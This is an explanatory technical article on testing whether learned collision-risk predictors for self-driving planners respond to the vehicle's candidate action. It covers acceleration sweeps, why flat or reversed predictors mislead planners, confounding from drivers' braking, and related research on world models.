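# Action-sensitivity tests for learned collision-risk predictors in driving

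## What does a collision-risk predictor do, and what does an action-sensitivity test check?

A collision-risk predictor is a trained model that outputs the probability of a collision within a stated time. Developers build these models to warn human drivers and to help self-driving software choose between manoeuvres. To help with that choice, the model's output has to depend on the vehicle's next action. An action-sensitivity test checks this by holding the traffic scene fixed, changing only the vehicle's possible acceleration, and comparing the resulting change in predicted risk with the change that should occur.

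Suppose a driving agent controls a vehicle, called the ego vehicle, that is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A car 30 m ahead in the same lane is moving at a steady 12 m/s. The agent has not yet chosen among its candidate actions, which are to brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

| Candidate action | Outcome over 3 s if the car ahead keeps its speed | Sound predictor | Insensitive predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
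| Brake at −4 m/s² | Gap never falls below 22 m | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Hold speed, 0 m/s² | 6 m left after 3 s | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Accelerate at +2 m/s² | Contact after about 2.8 s | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The distances follow from elementary kinematics, and the risks are invented for illustration. Holding speed has a risk of 0.10 rather than zero because the car ahead might brake. The insensitive predictor's 0.35 is the average of the sound column, so it is right for a driver who picks one of these actions at random, but it gives the agent no reason to brake.

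### Risk as a function of the scene and the action

In symbols, the quantity of interest is

R(s, a) = P(the ego vehicle collides between t and t + H, given scene s at time t and candidate action a).

H is the horizon, the length of future time over which a collision counts. In the scene above, a vehicle that holds its speed reaches the car ahead after 3.75 s, so lengthening the horizon from 3 s to 4 s raises the correct risk of holding speed from 0.10 to nearly 1. The action also needs a convention for how it extends over the horizon, because braking for a tenth of a second changes almost nothing. Either the ego vehicle holds the same acceleration for the whole horizon, as in the table, or a stands for a sequence of actions, or some driving policy takes over after the first step.

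Early work on learned risk left the action out. Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*, wanted to know 10 to 20 seconds ahead whether a highway scene would end badly, so that an automated vehicle could hand control back to a person or take another route. They ran each scene many times in simulation, with the ego vehicle following a fixed driver model, and trained a network on the resulting collision probabilities. What such a network learns is the risk of a scene under a policy π, the rule by which the vehicle picks its actions:

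R_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) R(s, a).

The 0.35 in the table is this sum with a weight of one third on each action.

Most predictors learn from yes-or-no outcomes instead of simulated frequencies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), which concerns robots and not road vehicles, describes the usual method. It labels each recorded stretch of motion y = 1 if a collision occurred between t and t + H and y = 0 otherwise, then trains the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −y log R − (1 − y) log(1 − R). On average this loss is smallest when R equals the true collision frequency, so the output can be read as a probability. The outcomes may come from real recordings or from a simulator. Real recordings alone are seldom enough because US drivers collide only about twice per million vehicle miles, as Wulfe and colleagues note.

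A predictor's output can be read as a probability if it is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases given a 0.3 end in a collision. The planner in *CoSel* (2026) computes the risk of a candidate path from the predicted motions of other road users. On constant-speed trial paths, a predicted risk of 0.35 went with an observed collision frequency of 0.24, which errs on the safe side. Training choices can cause much larger errors. Because collisions are rare, *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts each collision label twenty times in the loss. With a weight w, the loss is smallest when the prediction is wp/(wp + 1 − p) instead of the true risk p, so at w = 20 a true risk of 0.05 comes out as 0.51. This formula rises with p, so the candidates stay in the same order, and a badly calibrated predictor can therefore still respond correctly to the action. Conversely, the insensitive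 predictor in the table is perfectly calibrated for the random driver but does not respond to the action at all.

### Three designs: state-only, appended action, rollout

Predictors differ in where the action enters, if it enters anywhere.

A state-only predictor, such as the one behind the camera risk score in BADAS-3.0, receives only the scene. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) describes a billion-parameter network that takes two seconds of video from one forward camera and returns the current speed, the path just driven, a collision-risk score and six candidate trajectories for the next 6.4 seconds. A small sub-network, the risk head, produces the risk score from features of the whole clip. Its developers trained it on 1.88 million dashcam windows, using collision labels and the probabilities that an older model, BADAS-2.0, had assigned to the same windows. Those windows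 included no ego trajectory, and the risk head has no input for a candidate action. The score may well drop once the video shows the vehicle slowing down, but the agent cannot use it to predict beforehand how slowing down would change the risk.

The simplest remedy is to append the action to the scene features. *SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 40,000 simulated highway samples. The model receives a description of the scene plus one of five actions (accelerate, decelerate, keep speed, change lane left or right) and estimates whether a collision will follow within 2 seconds. These actions are named manoeuvres rather than accelerations in metres per second squared, but changing the action while keeping the rest of the input fixed can still change the predicted risk. It may not, because a network can receive the action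 as an input without using it.

The remaining design predicts the future first and estimates the risk from that prediction. It needs a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop under a given sequence of actions. The predicted future for one candidate sequence is called a rollout. In Qu and colleagues' system, each candidate has 16 acceleration and steering commands lasting 0.1 s each, for a horizon of 1.6 s. The world model generates 16 future states in one pass, as compact vectors rather than images. A risk head takes the present state together with each future state and outputs the probability that a collision has happened by that step. The actions affect the risk head's output only through the predicted future, so if the world model predicted the same future for braking and accelerating, any risk head would give both the same collision probabilities.

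A predicted future may or may not include other drivers' reactions to the ego vehicle. *CorrRisk-WM* (Guo and Langari, 2026) leaves them out. Its model forecasts the surrounding traffic without using the ego vehicle's plan, then compares each candidate path with that one forecast, because the same motion by another car can be harmless to one path and dangerous to another. Risk therefore varies with the action only through geometry and timing. This is probably good enough for a slower car ahead, but it misses part of the action's effect in a merge, where the other driver may yield.

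### Uses: warning, ranking, veto and penalty

A warning system needs to estimate only the risk of the scene, without comparing possible actions, because a person decides what to do. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues trained one such system, BADAS-2.0, on 178,500 labelled dashcam videos in *Beyond the Beep* (2026). By default, they treat a score of 0.75 as the threshold for a positive prediction. The system detected 91.3% of events before they happened, on average 1.31 s ahead for the events it caught. In *BADAS* (2025), which covers the previous generation, a learned model also outperformed hand-written rules. One version reached an average precision of 0.86 on a large dashcam collection, compared with 0.58 for a rule-based industrial forward-collision warning system. Average precision measures how well the scores rank collision clips above harmless ones, and 1 is perfect.

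Many recent planners generate a pool of candidate trajectories, then use a separate scorer to rank them and choose one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, built a scorer that takes the scene features with each trajectory and predicts nine quantities, including whether the trajectory stays free of collisions. The collision term multiplies the rest of the score, so a predicted collision gives a candidate a low score however comfortable or quick it is. On the training scenes, 16.6% of the trajectories proposed by a planner called DiffusionDrive failed the collision check.

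BADAS-3.0 also ranks its candidates, but it adds a safety selector to the risk head. The selector takes each of the six paths along with the risk score, and its developers trained it to pick the path closest to the human driver's among those that hit nobody. They then tested it on 89 real dashcam incidents, each paired with a "twin" clip from the same recording before the hazard came into view. To pass, a plan had to avoid the hazard in the incident and avoid needless hard braking or swerving in the twin. Goldshmidt and colleagues report that the selector raised the pass rate from 20% to 39% with the same six candidates and the same risk head. Any sensitivity to the action in this system is therefore in the selector, which outputs a preference among paths, not a probability of collision. Testing on the twins also penalizes indiscriminate braking. A control that always braked at 6 m/s² avoided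 98 of 100 incidents but failed 93% of the twins.

A driving system can also use a predictor to reject actions. In the system of Wu and colleagues, fixed rules such as emergency braking replace a chosen action when its predicted risk passes a threshold. In *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a learned critic checks each proposed motion for a collision within a short horizon, such as 2.5 s. If it predicts one, the planner proposes another motion, with the rejected proposals as extra input, until one passes or the attempts run out. The full planner cut the collision rate by more than 20% on Waymax, a driving simulator.

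Action sensitivity matters most when a planner uses predicted collision risk as a penalty. Every 0.1 s, the planner of Qu and colleagues scores 135 candidates in each of two rounds. It takes each candidate's predicted return, which is its expected reward for driving well, and subtracts 50 times the predicted collision probability averaged over the 16 steps. Since the risk head predicts whether a collision has happened *by* each step, earlier collisions get larger penalties. The penalty is 50 for a collision that is certain from the first step, which is about the whole return of a good candidate. It is 25 for a collision that becomes certain halfway through and about 3 for one that appears only at the last step. A state-only score would subtract the same amount from every candidate, so it would not change their ranking.

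### The test in four steps

There seems to be no published standard for the action-sensitivity test and no single paper that introduced it. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Freeze the scene. Pick one moment of traffic and keep every input that describes it unchanged.
2. Vary the acceleration. Run the predictor on that scene for a range of candidate accelerations, from hard braking to hard acceleration. This is an acceleration sweep.
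3. Record the risk. Predicted risk plotted against candidate acceleration gives the risk curve of the scene.
4. Compare it with what should happen. Physics or repeated simulation of the same scene supplies a reference curve.

In the opening scene, if the car ahead keeps its speed, the ego vehicle hits it within 3 s only if it accelerates at about 1.3 m/s² or more. The reference curve is therefore zero for all levels of braking and jumps to 1 near 1.3 m/s². Uncertainty about the other driver makes the curve rise gradually instead. The sound predictor's outputs in the table follow that shape. The insensitive predictor gives a risk of 0.35 for every action. A predictor that reversed the effect of the action would give lower risk at higher acceleration, which would reward the agent for driving at the car ahead.

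The sweep is an open-loop test because the candidate actions are never executed. In a closed-loop trial, the agent's actions take effect and change what it receives next, so a small early mistake can grow into a large one. Qu and colleagues evaluate their planner that way in two driving simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive. The sweep tests only the predictor, whereas a closed-loop trial tests the whole system at once, so a good planner can hide a poor risk model, or the reverse.

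### Why accuracy on recorded driving cannot replace it

Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) point out in *BranchDrive* that most driving datasets contain, for each scene, only the action the driver took and the future that followed. A test set of this kind consists of scenes s_i, actions a_i and outcomes y_i, with no scene occurring twice. Any accuracy figure for a predictor R on this set depends only on the outcomes and the predictions R(s_i, a_i). A second predictor that returns R(s_i, a_i) for scene s_i, whatever candidate action it receives, would therefore have the same average precision, calibration and every other accuracy measure, even though its risk curve is flat in every scene. This example is realistic, because a network that infers from the scene what the driver was about to do behaves much like the second predictor.

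A model can predict collisions accurately without being sensitive to the driver's actions. Goldshmidt and colleagues report an average precision of 0.995 for the BADAS-3.0 risk head on 884 clips of rare and difficult situations, though it has no input for a candidate action. It is an excellent warning model, but the clips don't show what would have happened if the driver had braked a second earlier, so its accuracy on them provides no information about that.

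More recordings of the same kind do not help, because each new scene also contains only one action. The outcomes of other actions have to come from another source. Guo and colleagues make the same point about training on expert driving, where alternative futures are unavailable without rollouts, and they use a world model to generate them. Khanzada and colleagues go back to the simulator. They replay the run-up to each of 606 decision points and have the ego vehicle carry out twelve alternatives to the expert's choice for 2.5 s each, including braking and accelerating at three strengths each.

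## Why is it unsafe for a predictor to ignore the vehicle's own action?

A flat predictor, meaning one that gives every candidate action the same risk, becomes dangerous when a driving system acts on its output. When a planner uses risk as a penalty, the score of an action is

J(a) = G(a) − W R(s, a).

The planner scores each action as G(a) − W·R(s, a), where G(a) is the predicted return, R(s, a) is the predicted collision risk, and W is the weight of the risk penalty. If R(s, a) equals the same number c for every action, every score drops by the same amount, Wc, and the planner picks the action with the highest predicted return. If an engineer notices the vehicle driving too close to others and raises W from 50 to 5,000, the planner will still choose the same actions.

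The table uses the earlier example of a slower car 30 m ahead, with W set to 50. The returns and the reversed risks are invented.

| Candidate action | Return | Sound predictor: risk, score | Flat predictor: risk, score | Reversed predictor: risk, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at −4 m/s² | 40 | 0.01, 39.5 | 0.35, 22.5 | 0.60, 10.0 |
| Hold speed | 46 | 0.10, **41.0** | 0.35, 28.5 | 0.35, 28.5 |
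| Accelerate at +2 m/s² | 48 | 0.95, 0.5 | 0.35, **30.5** | 0.10, **43.0** |

With the sound predictor, the planner holds its speed but brakes if W rises above about 67, so raising W can make it more cautious. With the flat predictor, the planner accelerates into the car ahead, because accelerating scores 2 points higher than holding speed and 8 points higher than braking at any value of W.

Planners that blend candidates instead of choosing one have the same problem. Qu and colleagues' planner averages its 16 best candidates with weights proportional to exp(0.25 J). Subtracting a constant from every J multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the average doesn't change.

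A predictor may also respond too weakly to the action. Predicted risk changes the choice between two actions only if W times the difference in risk exceeds the difference in return. At W = 50, the predictor has to rate accelerating more than 0.04 riskier than holding to overturn a 2-point advantage in return, and more than 0.16 riskier than braking to overturn an 8-point advantage. Raising W can compensate if the predicted differences in risk are too small but in the right proportion. It also magnifies every error in those differences, and it doesn't help if the predictor ignores the action entirely.

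With a flat predictor, the planner makes the same choices as it would at W = 0, so an experiment that removes the risk term also measures the effect of a flat predictor. Qu and colleagues ran such an experiment on 76 routes in the CARLA simulator, three times each. Without the risk term, their planner hit pedestrians 20.6 times per 100 km instead of 12.7, and the share of routes it completed without a collision fell from 50% to 38%. Collisions with vehicles rose only from 28.3 to 31.7 per 100 km, which is within the spread between runs. The planner still had some protection because the return in this system includes a penalty for collisions. The increase in collisions would presumably be larger for a planner that relied on the risk term alone.

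This fault is hard to identify after a crash, because a planner with a flat predictor and a planner with W set too low drive into the same car in the same way. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of how such systems fail, assigns each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. It distinguishes a model that predicts the wrong consequence of an action from a planner that disregards a correctly predicted risk, and notes that the final collision alone cannot establish which came first. Investigators have to examine the predicted risks of the candidate actions to tell the two apart.

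### Vetoes and reversed predictors

A flat predictor assigns the same risk to every candidate action, so a veto based on a risk threshold either allows all of them or blocks all of them. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 allows accelerating, which has a true risk of 0.95, while a threshold of 0.3 blocks braking, which has a true risk of 0.01.

If the predictor rejects every proposed motion, the result depends on the system's fallback. CorrectionPlanner, which proposes another motion after each rejection, would use up its attempts without finding one that passes. A system that falls back on emergency braking would brake. That may well be the right response, but the scene alone would have triggered it, so the veto would be functioning as a warning system connected to the brakes.

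A reversed predictor is worse than no predictor. In the last column of the table, accelerating leads braking by 33 points instead of 8, and increasing W widens the gap. A veto threshold of 0.5 would forbid braking and permit acceleration. Qu and colleagues warn that a risk head trained only on recorded driving can become reversed in this way, because hard braking and danger often occur together in the recordings.

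The same paper contains a short proof that shows which errors do the damage. Let J* be the score a planner would compute from the true outcomes, and let e(a) = J(a) − J*(a) be the error for action a. Call the truly best action a* and the planner's choice â. The planner chose â because J(â) ≥ J(a*), and it follows that

J*(a*) − J*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a*).

The left side is the risk added by choosing the wrong action. Suppose the sound predictor's scores in the table are the true risks. The flat predictor then overestimates the risk of accelerating by 30 points and underestimates the risk of holding by 12.5, so the bound is 42.5 points. The actual loss is 40.5. If a predictor is instead 0.2 too high for every action in the scene, its two errors are equal, the bound is zero, and the planner still chooses the best action. A planner can therefore tolerate a large error in the overall level of risk,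 but not in the differences between actions.

### High accuracy across scenes, guesswork within them

The usual accuracy measures mostly reward a predictor for telling dangerous scenes from safe ones, rather than for telling which action is dangerous within a scene. AUROC, for example, is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen collision case above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A test might have ten scenes with two cases each, one where the ego vehicle brakes and one where it holds its speed. Nine scenes show an empty road, where neither action causes a collision. The tenth shows a stopped queue, where holding speed causes a collision and braking does not.

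A state-only predictor that gives 0.5 to both cases at the queue and 0 to all the others is perfectly calibrated on this test. It ranks the single collision above 18 of the 19 harmless cases and ties it with the other, so its AUROC is 18.5/19, or 0.97. Within the queue scene, the only one where the action matters, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If only one scene in a hundred were dangerous, its overall AUROC would rise to 0.997. Making hazards rarer in the test set therefore improves the predictor's score without making the predictor more useful for planning.

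Qu and colleagues compared different scenes by testing their risk head on 450 recorded collisions and 150 stretches of uneventful driving. They gave the world model the actions each driver went on to take. From 1.1 s before impact onwards, the head separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.998. The AUROC was already 0.88 at 3 s before impact, even though the head's horizon is only 1.6 s and the correct answer at that point is "no collision" for both groups. The head must have been responding to how dangerous the situation was, since the actions within the horizon had not yet caused a collision.

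The same paper also reports on 68 collisions that the finished system caused in closed loop while moving. The head again separated the moments before these collisions from ordinary driving, with an AUROC of 0.89 at 2 s before impact and 0.95 at 0.1 s. Yet the median collision probability it assigned to the planner's own plan stayed below 0.02 until impact. At W = 50, this lowers a plan's score by about one point, while a good plan scores about 50. Some of this is a selection effect, because the planner avoids plans with a high predicted risk and the remaining collisions are mostly ones that the head missed. The head does receive the action, through the world model, so the result does not prove that its predictions are insensitive to the action. But it shows that a risk score can rank moments well and still give the planner almost no reason to change a plan that ends in a crash.

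### The information that a state-only predictor cannot recover

More data or a larger network will not repair a state-only predictor, and a short calculation shows how much it must miss. Fix one scene. Let p_a be the true collision risk of action a, let ρ(a) be the share of the test that uses action a, and let p̄ = Σ_a ρ(a) p_a be the average risk. The predictor returns a single number g for the scene. The usual measure of its error on one action is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

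D(p_a ‖ g) = p_a log₂(p_a / g) + (1 − p_a) log₂((1 − p_a) / (1 − g)),

which is the extra cross-entropy loss, in bits, from predicting g when the truth is p_a.

To average this over the actions, split the first logarithm into log₂(p_a / p̄) + log₂(p̄ / g), and split the second in the same way. In the parts that contain g, the logarithm no longer depends on the action, so averaging replaces p_a with p̄. The result is

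Σ_a ρ(a) D(p_a ‖ g) = Σ_a ρ(a) D(p_a ‖ p̄) + D(p̄ ‖ g).

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the action and the outcome, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about a collision. It does not contain g, so no choice of g can reduce it. The second term is never negative and is zero when g equals the average risk p̄.

If two equally likely actions have collision risks of 0.9 and 0.1, a predictor that returns the average, 0.5, has a loss of 1 bit per case. A predictor that receives the action and returns its correct risk has a loss of 0.47 bits, because the outcome is still uncertain once the action is known. The difference of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between the action and the outcome, and no state-only predictor can recover it. Returning 0.3 instead of 0.5 would add 0.13 bits to the loss. For the three actions in the table, with the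 sound predictor's risks and equal weights, the unrecoverable part is 0.66 bits.

The gap depends on which actions the test contains. Suppose holding speed carries a risk of 0.9 and braking a risk of 0.1, and the recorded drivers brake in 95% of such scenes. The average risk is then 0.14, and the mutual information falls to 0.12 bits. If every driver brakes, the mutual information is zero, and a state-only predictor can achieve the best possible loss. The planner still needs the 0.9 risk estimate for holding speed, but a predictor that leaves it out incurs hardly any extra loss on recorded driving.

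Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves the same identity in a more general form. The outcome can be any future observation or state from a finite set, not just a collision, and the result is an average over many situations. The predictor may know all the vehicle's past actions; the gap arises because it doesn't know the one being considered. Yu also lets the evaluator choose the mix of candidate actions independently of what the demonstrators did, so a test can keep the gap from shrinking the way it did in the braking example.

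In the second half of the theorem, Yu proves that an exact action-conditioned model has no error. Adding the action to a network's inputs removes the limit but does not by itself make the model exact. Yu's results are mathematical and include no driving experiment. Yu recommends testing predictions from the same state under several specified actions, as in an acceleration sweep.

### Systems with one fixed response

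All this assumes that the system has to choose among actions, and many safety systems never do. An automatic emergency brake has one response and decides only when to trigger it. What it needs to know is the benefit of braking,

B(s) = R(s, current plan) − R(s, brake).

If braking is almost always safe, the second term is close to zero and the first is enough. The predictor then only has to give one risk score per moment, and being able to rank five levels of acceleration as well would not help.

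The best evidence for this position comes from Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025). *CATPlan* attaches a small collision monitor, since renamed RiskMonitor, to an existing driving network without retraining that network. The network is an end-to-end planner, which turns camera images directly into a path for the next few seconds. Inside the planner, one vector represents the planned path and others represent the surrounding road users. RiskMonitor compares the path vector with the road-user vectors and outputs the probability that the planned path comes within 1 m of a road user in the next 3 s. A newer version, RiskMonitor-G, also receives the predicted distance between the planned path and each road user at half-second steps. On recorded city driving, it reached an AUROC of about 90% for four different planners.

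Xiong and colleagues then let the monitor brake a car driven by UniAD, one of these planners. They used NeuroNCAP (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024), a simulator that reconstructs real street recordings and inserts a vehicle on a collision course. Each run starts about 4 s before impact. The inserted vehicle stands in the lane, crosses it from the side, or approaches head-on after drifting out of its own lane. The braking rule is crude. Once the risk score reaches a threshold, the car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² until it stops, then stays there until the run ends.

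Over 1,000 runs, averaged over the three scenario types, this rule cut the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%, a relative reduction of 62.9%. The comparison baseline triggered the same brakes using a hand-written check of whether the planned path overlaps the predicted positions of other road users.

| Scenario | UniAD alone | Brakes triggered by RiskMonitor-G | Brakes triggered by the hand-written check |
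|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 36.6% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 23.7% | 33.3% |

This is a large safety gain from a monitor that never compares two actions, so the objection holds for systems of this kind. But RiskMonitor takes both the scene and the planned path as input, and its training labels record whether that path would have led to a near-collision, so it estimates R(s, current plan). In the earlier example where 95% of drivers brake, a state-only predictor would return 0.14 even when the plan is to hold speed, which carries a risk of 0.9. A brake with a threshold of 0.5 would then not fire. Even a fixed-response system therefore needs a risk score for the plan the vehicle is about to carry out.

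The approach also depends on braking being the right response, which it is not in the scenarios with an oncoming vehicle. Ljungbergh and colleagues designed these so that braking only lowers the impact speed and the car has to steer to escape. Braking still prevented some crashes, probably because the oncoming vehicle follows a fixed path and a car that stops early enough may not be on it. But more than half of the runs ended in a collision, and a better risk score would help only by triggering the brakes sooner. In the side scenarios, the car can escape either by braking or by steering slightly and speeding past, and a system would need a risk estimate for each option to choose between them.

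NeuroNCAP also doesn't measure the harm from needless braking, because every run in it contains a real hazard. On ordinary recorded driving, Xiong and colleagues found that the monitor caught 71% to 84% of the dangerous plans, depending on the planner, when its threshold allowed one false alarm every 30 seconds, and 34% to 54% when it allowed one every two minutes. They call the braking rule a proof of concept and do not claim that it is ready for the road. A needless emergency stop is itself risky if another car is following closely, and the fixed-response argument sets this risk, R(s, brake), to zero.

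One improvement Xiong and colleagues suggest is to brake less hard when the monitor is less confident. The system would then have to choose among several levels of braking, but the current plan's score does not measure how much risk would remain under gentle braking. Two plans can both score 0.6 even though braking at 2 m/s² would make one safe and leave the other almost as dangerous as before. To choose how hard to brake, the system needs the predicted risk at each level.

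## Why do trained predictors ignore or misread the action?

When a network receives the candidate action as an input, its predicted risk can depend on that action, but training determines whether it does and in which direction. A network trained on recorded driving may learn that braking causes crashes, or it may ignore the action because using it doesn't improve predictions on that data. A small network may also fail to predict where an action leads.

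### Drivers brake when there is danger

Drivers brake hard when something is going wrong, so recordings with hard braking contain many crashes, even though the braking prevented others. The hazard affects both the action and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 recordings show a dangerous scene.

| Recordings | Number | Crashes | Crash rate |
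|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, hard braking | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Danger, no hard braking | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| No danger, hard braking | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| No danger, no hard braking | 891 | 0 | 0% |
| **All with hard braking** | 99 | 9 | **9.1%** |
| **All without hard braking** | 901 | 5 | **0.55%** |

In the dangerous scenes, hard braking cuts the crash rate from 50% to 10%. But a network that received only the action would learn a risk of 9.1% for hard braking and 0.55% for all other actions, so hard braking would appear about 16 times riskier.

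The two figures come from very different mixes of scenes. For an action a, the network learns

P(crash | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) P(crash | s, a),

and 91% of the recordings with hard braking show danger, against 1.1% of the others. To isolate the effect of the action, both actions need the same mix of scenes:

P(crash | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) P(crash | s, a).

The notation do(a) means setting the action to a regardless of the scene. In the example, the overall risk is 1% with hard braking and 5% with no braking, so braking cuts the risk to a fifth.

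A predictor that also receives the scene can learn the 10% and the 50% separately, and the error disappears. This works only if the input contains everything that influenced both the driver's action and the outcome, and often it doesn't. A driver may hear a siren, or notice a child between parked cars whom the camera barely resolves. Drivers also differ. An alert driver brakes earlier and also steers better, which makes early braking look more effective than it is.

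Better perception leaves fewer scenes in which the predictor gets the effect of braking backwards, but the error in those scenes is larger. Suppose the camera misses the hazard in 20 of the 100 dangerous scenes, and drivers brake hard in 18 of those 20. The network gets the visibly dangerous scenes right. Among the 920 scenes that look safe, 27 contain hard braking and, on average, 1.8 crashes, a rate of 6.7%. The other 893 contain one crash on average, a rate of 0.11%. Braking therefore looks about 60 times riskier than not braking in these scenes, although it would really cut the risk from 1.1% to 0.2%. More recordings from the same camera would only make the estimates of 6.7% and 0.11% more precise.

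To counter this reversal, Qu and colleagues penalize the model during training whenever it predicts a higher risk for a copy of the recorded actions with harder braking than for the original.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Researchers had already found a related fault in imitation learning, where a network learns to drive by predicting an expert's action from the scene, so the action is an output rather than an input. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with two networks. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the expert's actions well, but the first drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

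De Haan and colleagues reproduced the pattern in experiments that added the expert's previous action to the input. In the video game Pong, for instance, they printed it as a number on the screen. The network with the number predicted held-out expert actions better than the network without it, but scored worse when it played. They also point to an earlier driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past path had a lower prediction error on held-out data than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99), but it covered about half the distance and needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. It also averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the counts varied widely.

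One remedy is to train a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the network act and measuring its reward. Both methods require new interaction, because the right and wrong explanations fit the recordings equally well.

Later work disputed the cause of these failures more than the failures themselves. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that these experiments contain no true confounder, since the network observes every relevant variable. They blame either limited data or a network that cannot represent the expert's behaviour, combined with a feedback loop that makes small errors grow. For example, one mistaken touch of the brake enters the next input and prompts another. They note that plain imitation would recover the expert's behaviour given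 unlimited data covering every situation. They agree with de Haan and colleagues that a hidden common cause would make imitation fail even with unlimited data, and *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise treats hidden confounders as a separate problem.

That separate problem is the relevant one when a camera misses the child between the cars. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses the dashboard light example, with the road hazard as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light. It notes that earlier practical remedies assume the hidden cause is contained in the observations or can be observed directly.

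Nobody has found a general fix for the observed kind either. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, review the best-known cases. In the inertia problem, a driving network that receives its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a network that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. They write that each case has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another, except for consulting an expert throughout training, which is expensive.

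Past speeds and brake lights help a risk predictor infer what the driver is about to do. If it can infer the action from the scene, it can predict risk without using the action input.

### Competent drivers leave most actions untried

In the invented example, the 50% risk of not braking in danger is estimated from ten recordings. Five of them ended in a crash, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81%. If the drivers had braked in all 100 dangerous scenes, the recordings would provide no evidence about the risk of not braking. To learn the effect of an action, a predictor needs overlap, meaning that each action it will have to judge sometimes occurs in each kind of scene. Recordings of good drivers have little overlap because good drivers rarely fail to brake in danger.

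A fuller description of the scene reduces confounding because it leaves fewer hidden causes, but it also makes the driver's action easier to predict. That leaves less independent variation in the action for learning its effect on collision risk.

Like risk heads, world models can learn to ignore the action. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyGoal* that if an expert always takes the same action in a given state, a world model can predict the result of that action whatever action it receives and still make no error on the expert's data.

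To see whether trained models drift towards this solution, Nam and colleagues hold a recorded state fixed and replace its action with each of nine substitutes. They choose the substitutes from the range of actions in the training data, so that none of them is exotic. The sensitivity of the model in state s, where the expert took action a, is

S(s) = (1/|A|) Σ_{a′ ∈ A} ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖.

Here A is the set of substitutes, and φ is the model's internal representation of its prediction. A model that ignores the action scores zero. The measure was applied to LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from camera images and predicts the next state as a compact vector. It was tested on four simulated tasks, none of which involves driving.

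Sensitivity fell where the experts' goal left them little choice. In TwoRoom, a navigation task with two rooms and one narrow opening, it fell as the experts headed for the opening. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, it fell as they approached the block. It also fell when a robot arm carried a peg towards its slot, and when another arm handled a cube close to the table, where most of the recorded motion is vertical.

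This is a correlation, and Nam and colleagues caution that a low score does not prove that the predictions are wrong, since an action may really matter less in some places than in others. Their benchmark includes a harder test, with eight new tasks that combine familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways, such as steering around the T-shaped block instead of pushing it. Models trained only on the original tasks often did much worse on the new ones. Some of these failures came from how the models processed camera images, so they also trained models that received the true positions directly. These models planned as well as before, or better, when the new task required only free movement. When it required contact with an object, planning got consistently worse and prediction errors often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand.

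A model can therefore still make some predictions correctly where overlap is missing. A push to the left has the same effect in any empty part of the room, so a model can learn that effect in one place and use it in another. By analogy, a driving model could learn from ordinary stops how braking changes the ego vehicle's speed, then apply that in an emergency where every recorded driver braked. It cannot use the same approach to predict whether another driver will yield or what happens when two vehicles meet.

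*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives examples that look like this fault in driving. Its test gives each model the current view and the ego vehicle's recorded path into a collision. In one case, the model Vista generated a future in which the other vehicle, a van, vanished, and the model GEM generated one in which the ego vehicle stopped, contrary to the path it was given. In a rear-end collision, Vista's future showed the car ahead keeping pace with the ego vehicle, and GEM's showed it accelerating away. A risk head that scored any of these futures would assign a low risk to an action that in fact ended in a crash.

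A planner makes matters worse because it picks the candidate with the best predicted score. Qu and colleagues prove that even if a model's errors average zero for every candidate, the model on average overestimates the score of the candidate the planner selects. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The candidate that looks best will then appear, on average, 7.7 points better than it is. Errors are typically largest for candidates outside the training data, so the planner tends to favour actions that no recorded driver tried.

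### The training loss never compares two actions

Even if recordings contained some of every action, the usual training loss would not ask the model to compare them. A world model P that predicts the next state z_{t+1} from the state z_t and the recorded action a_t typically minimises

‖P(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖².

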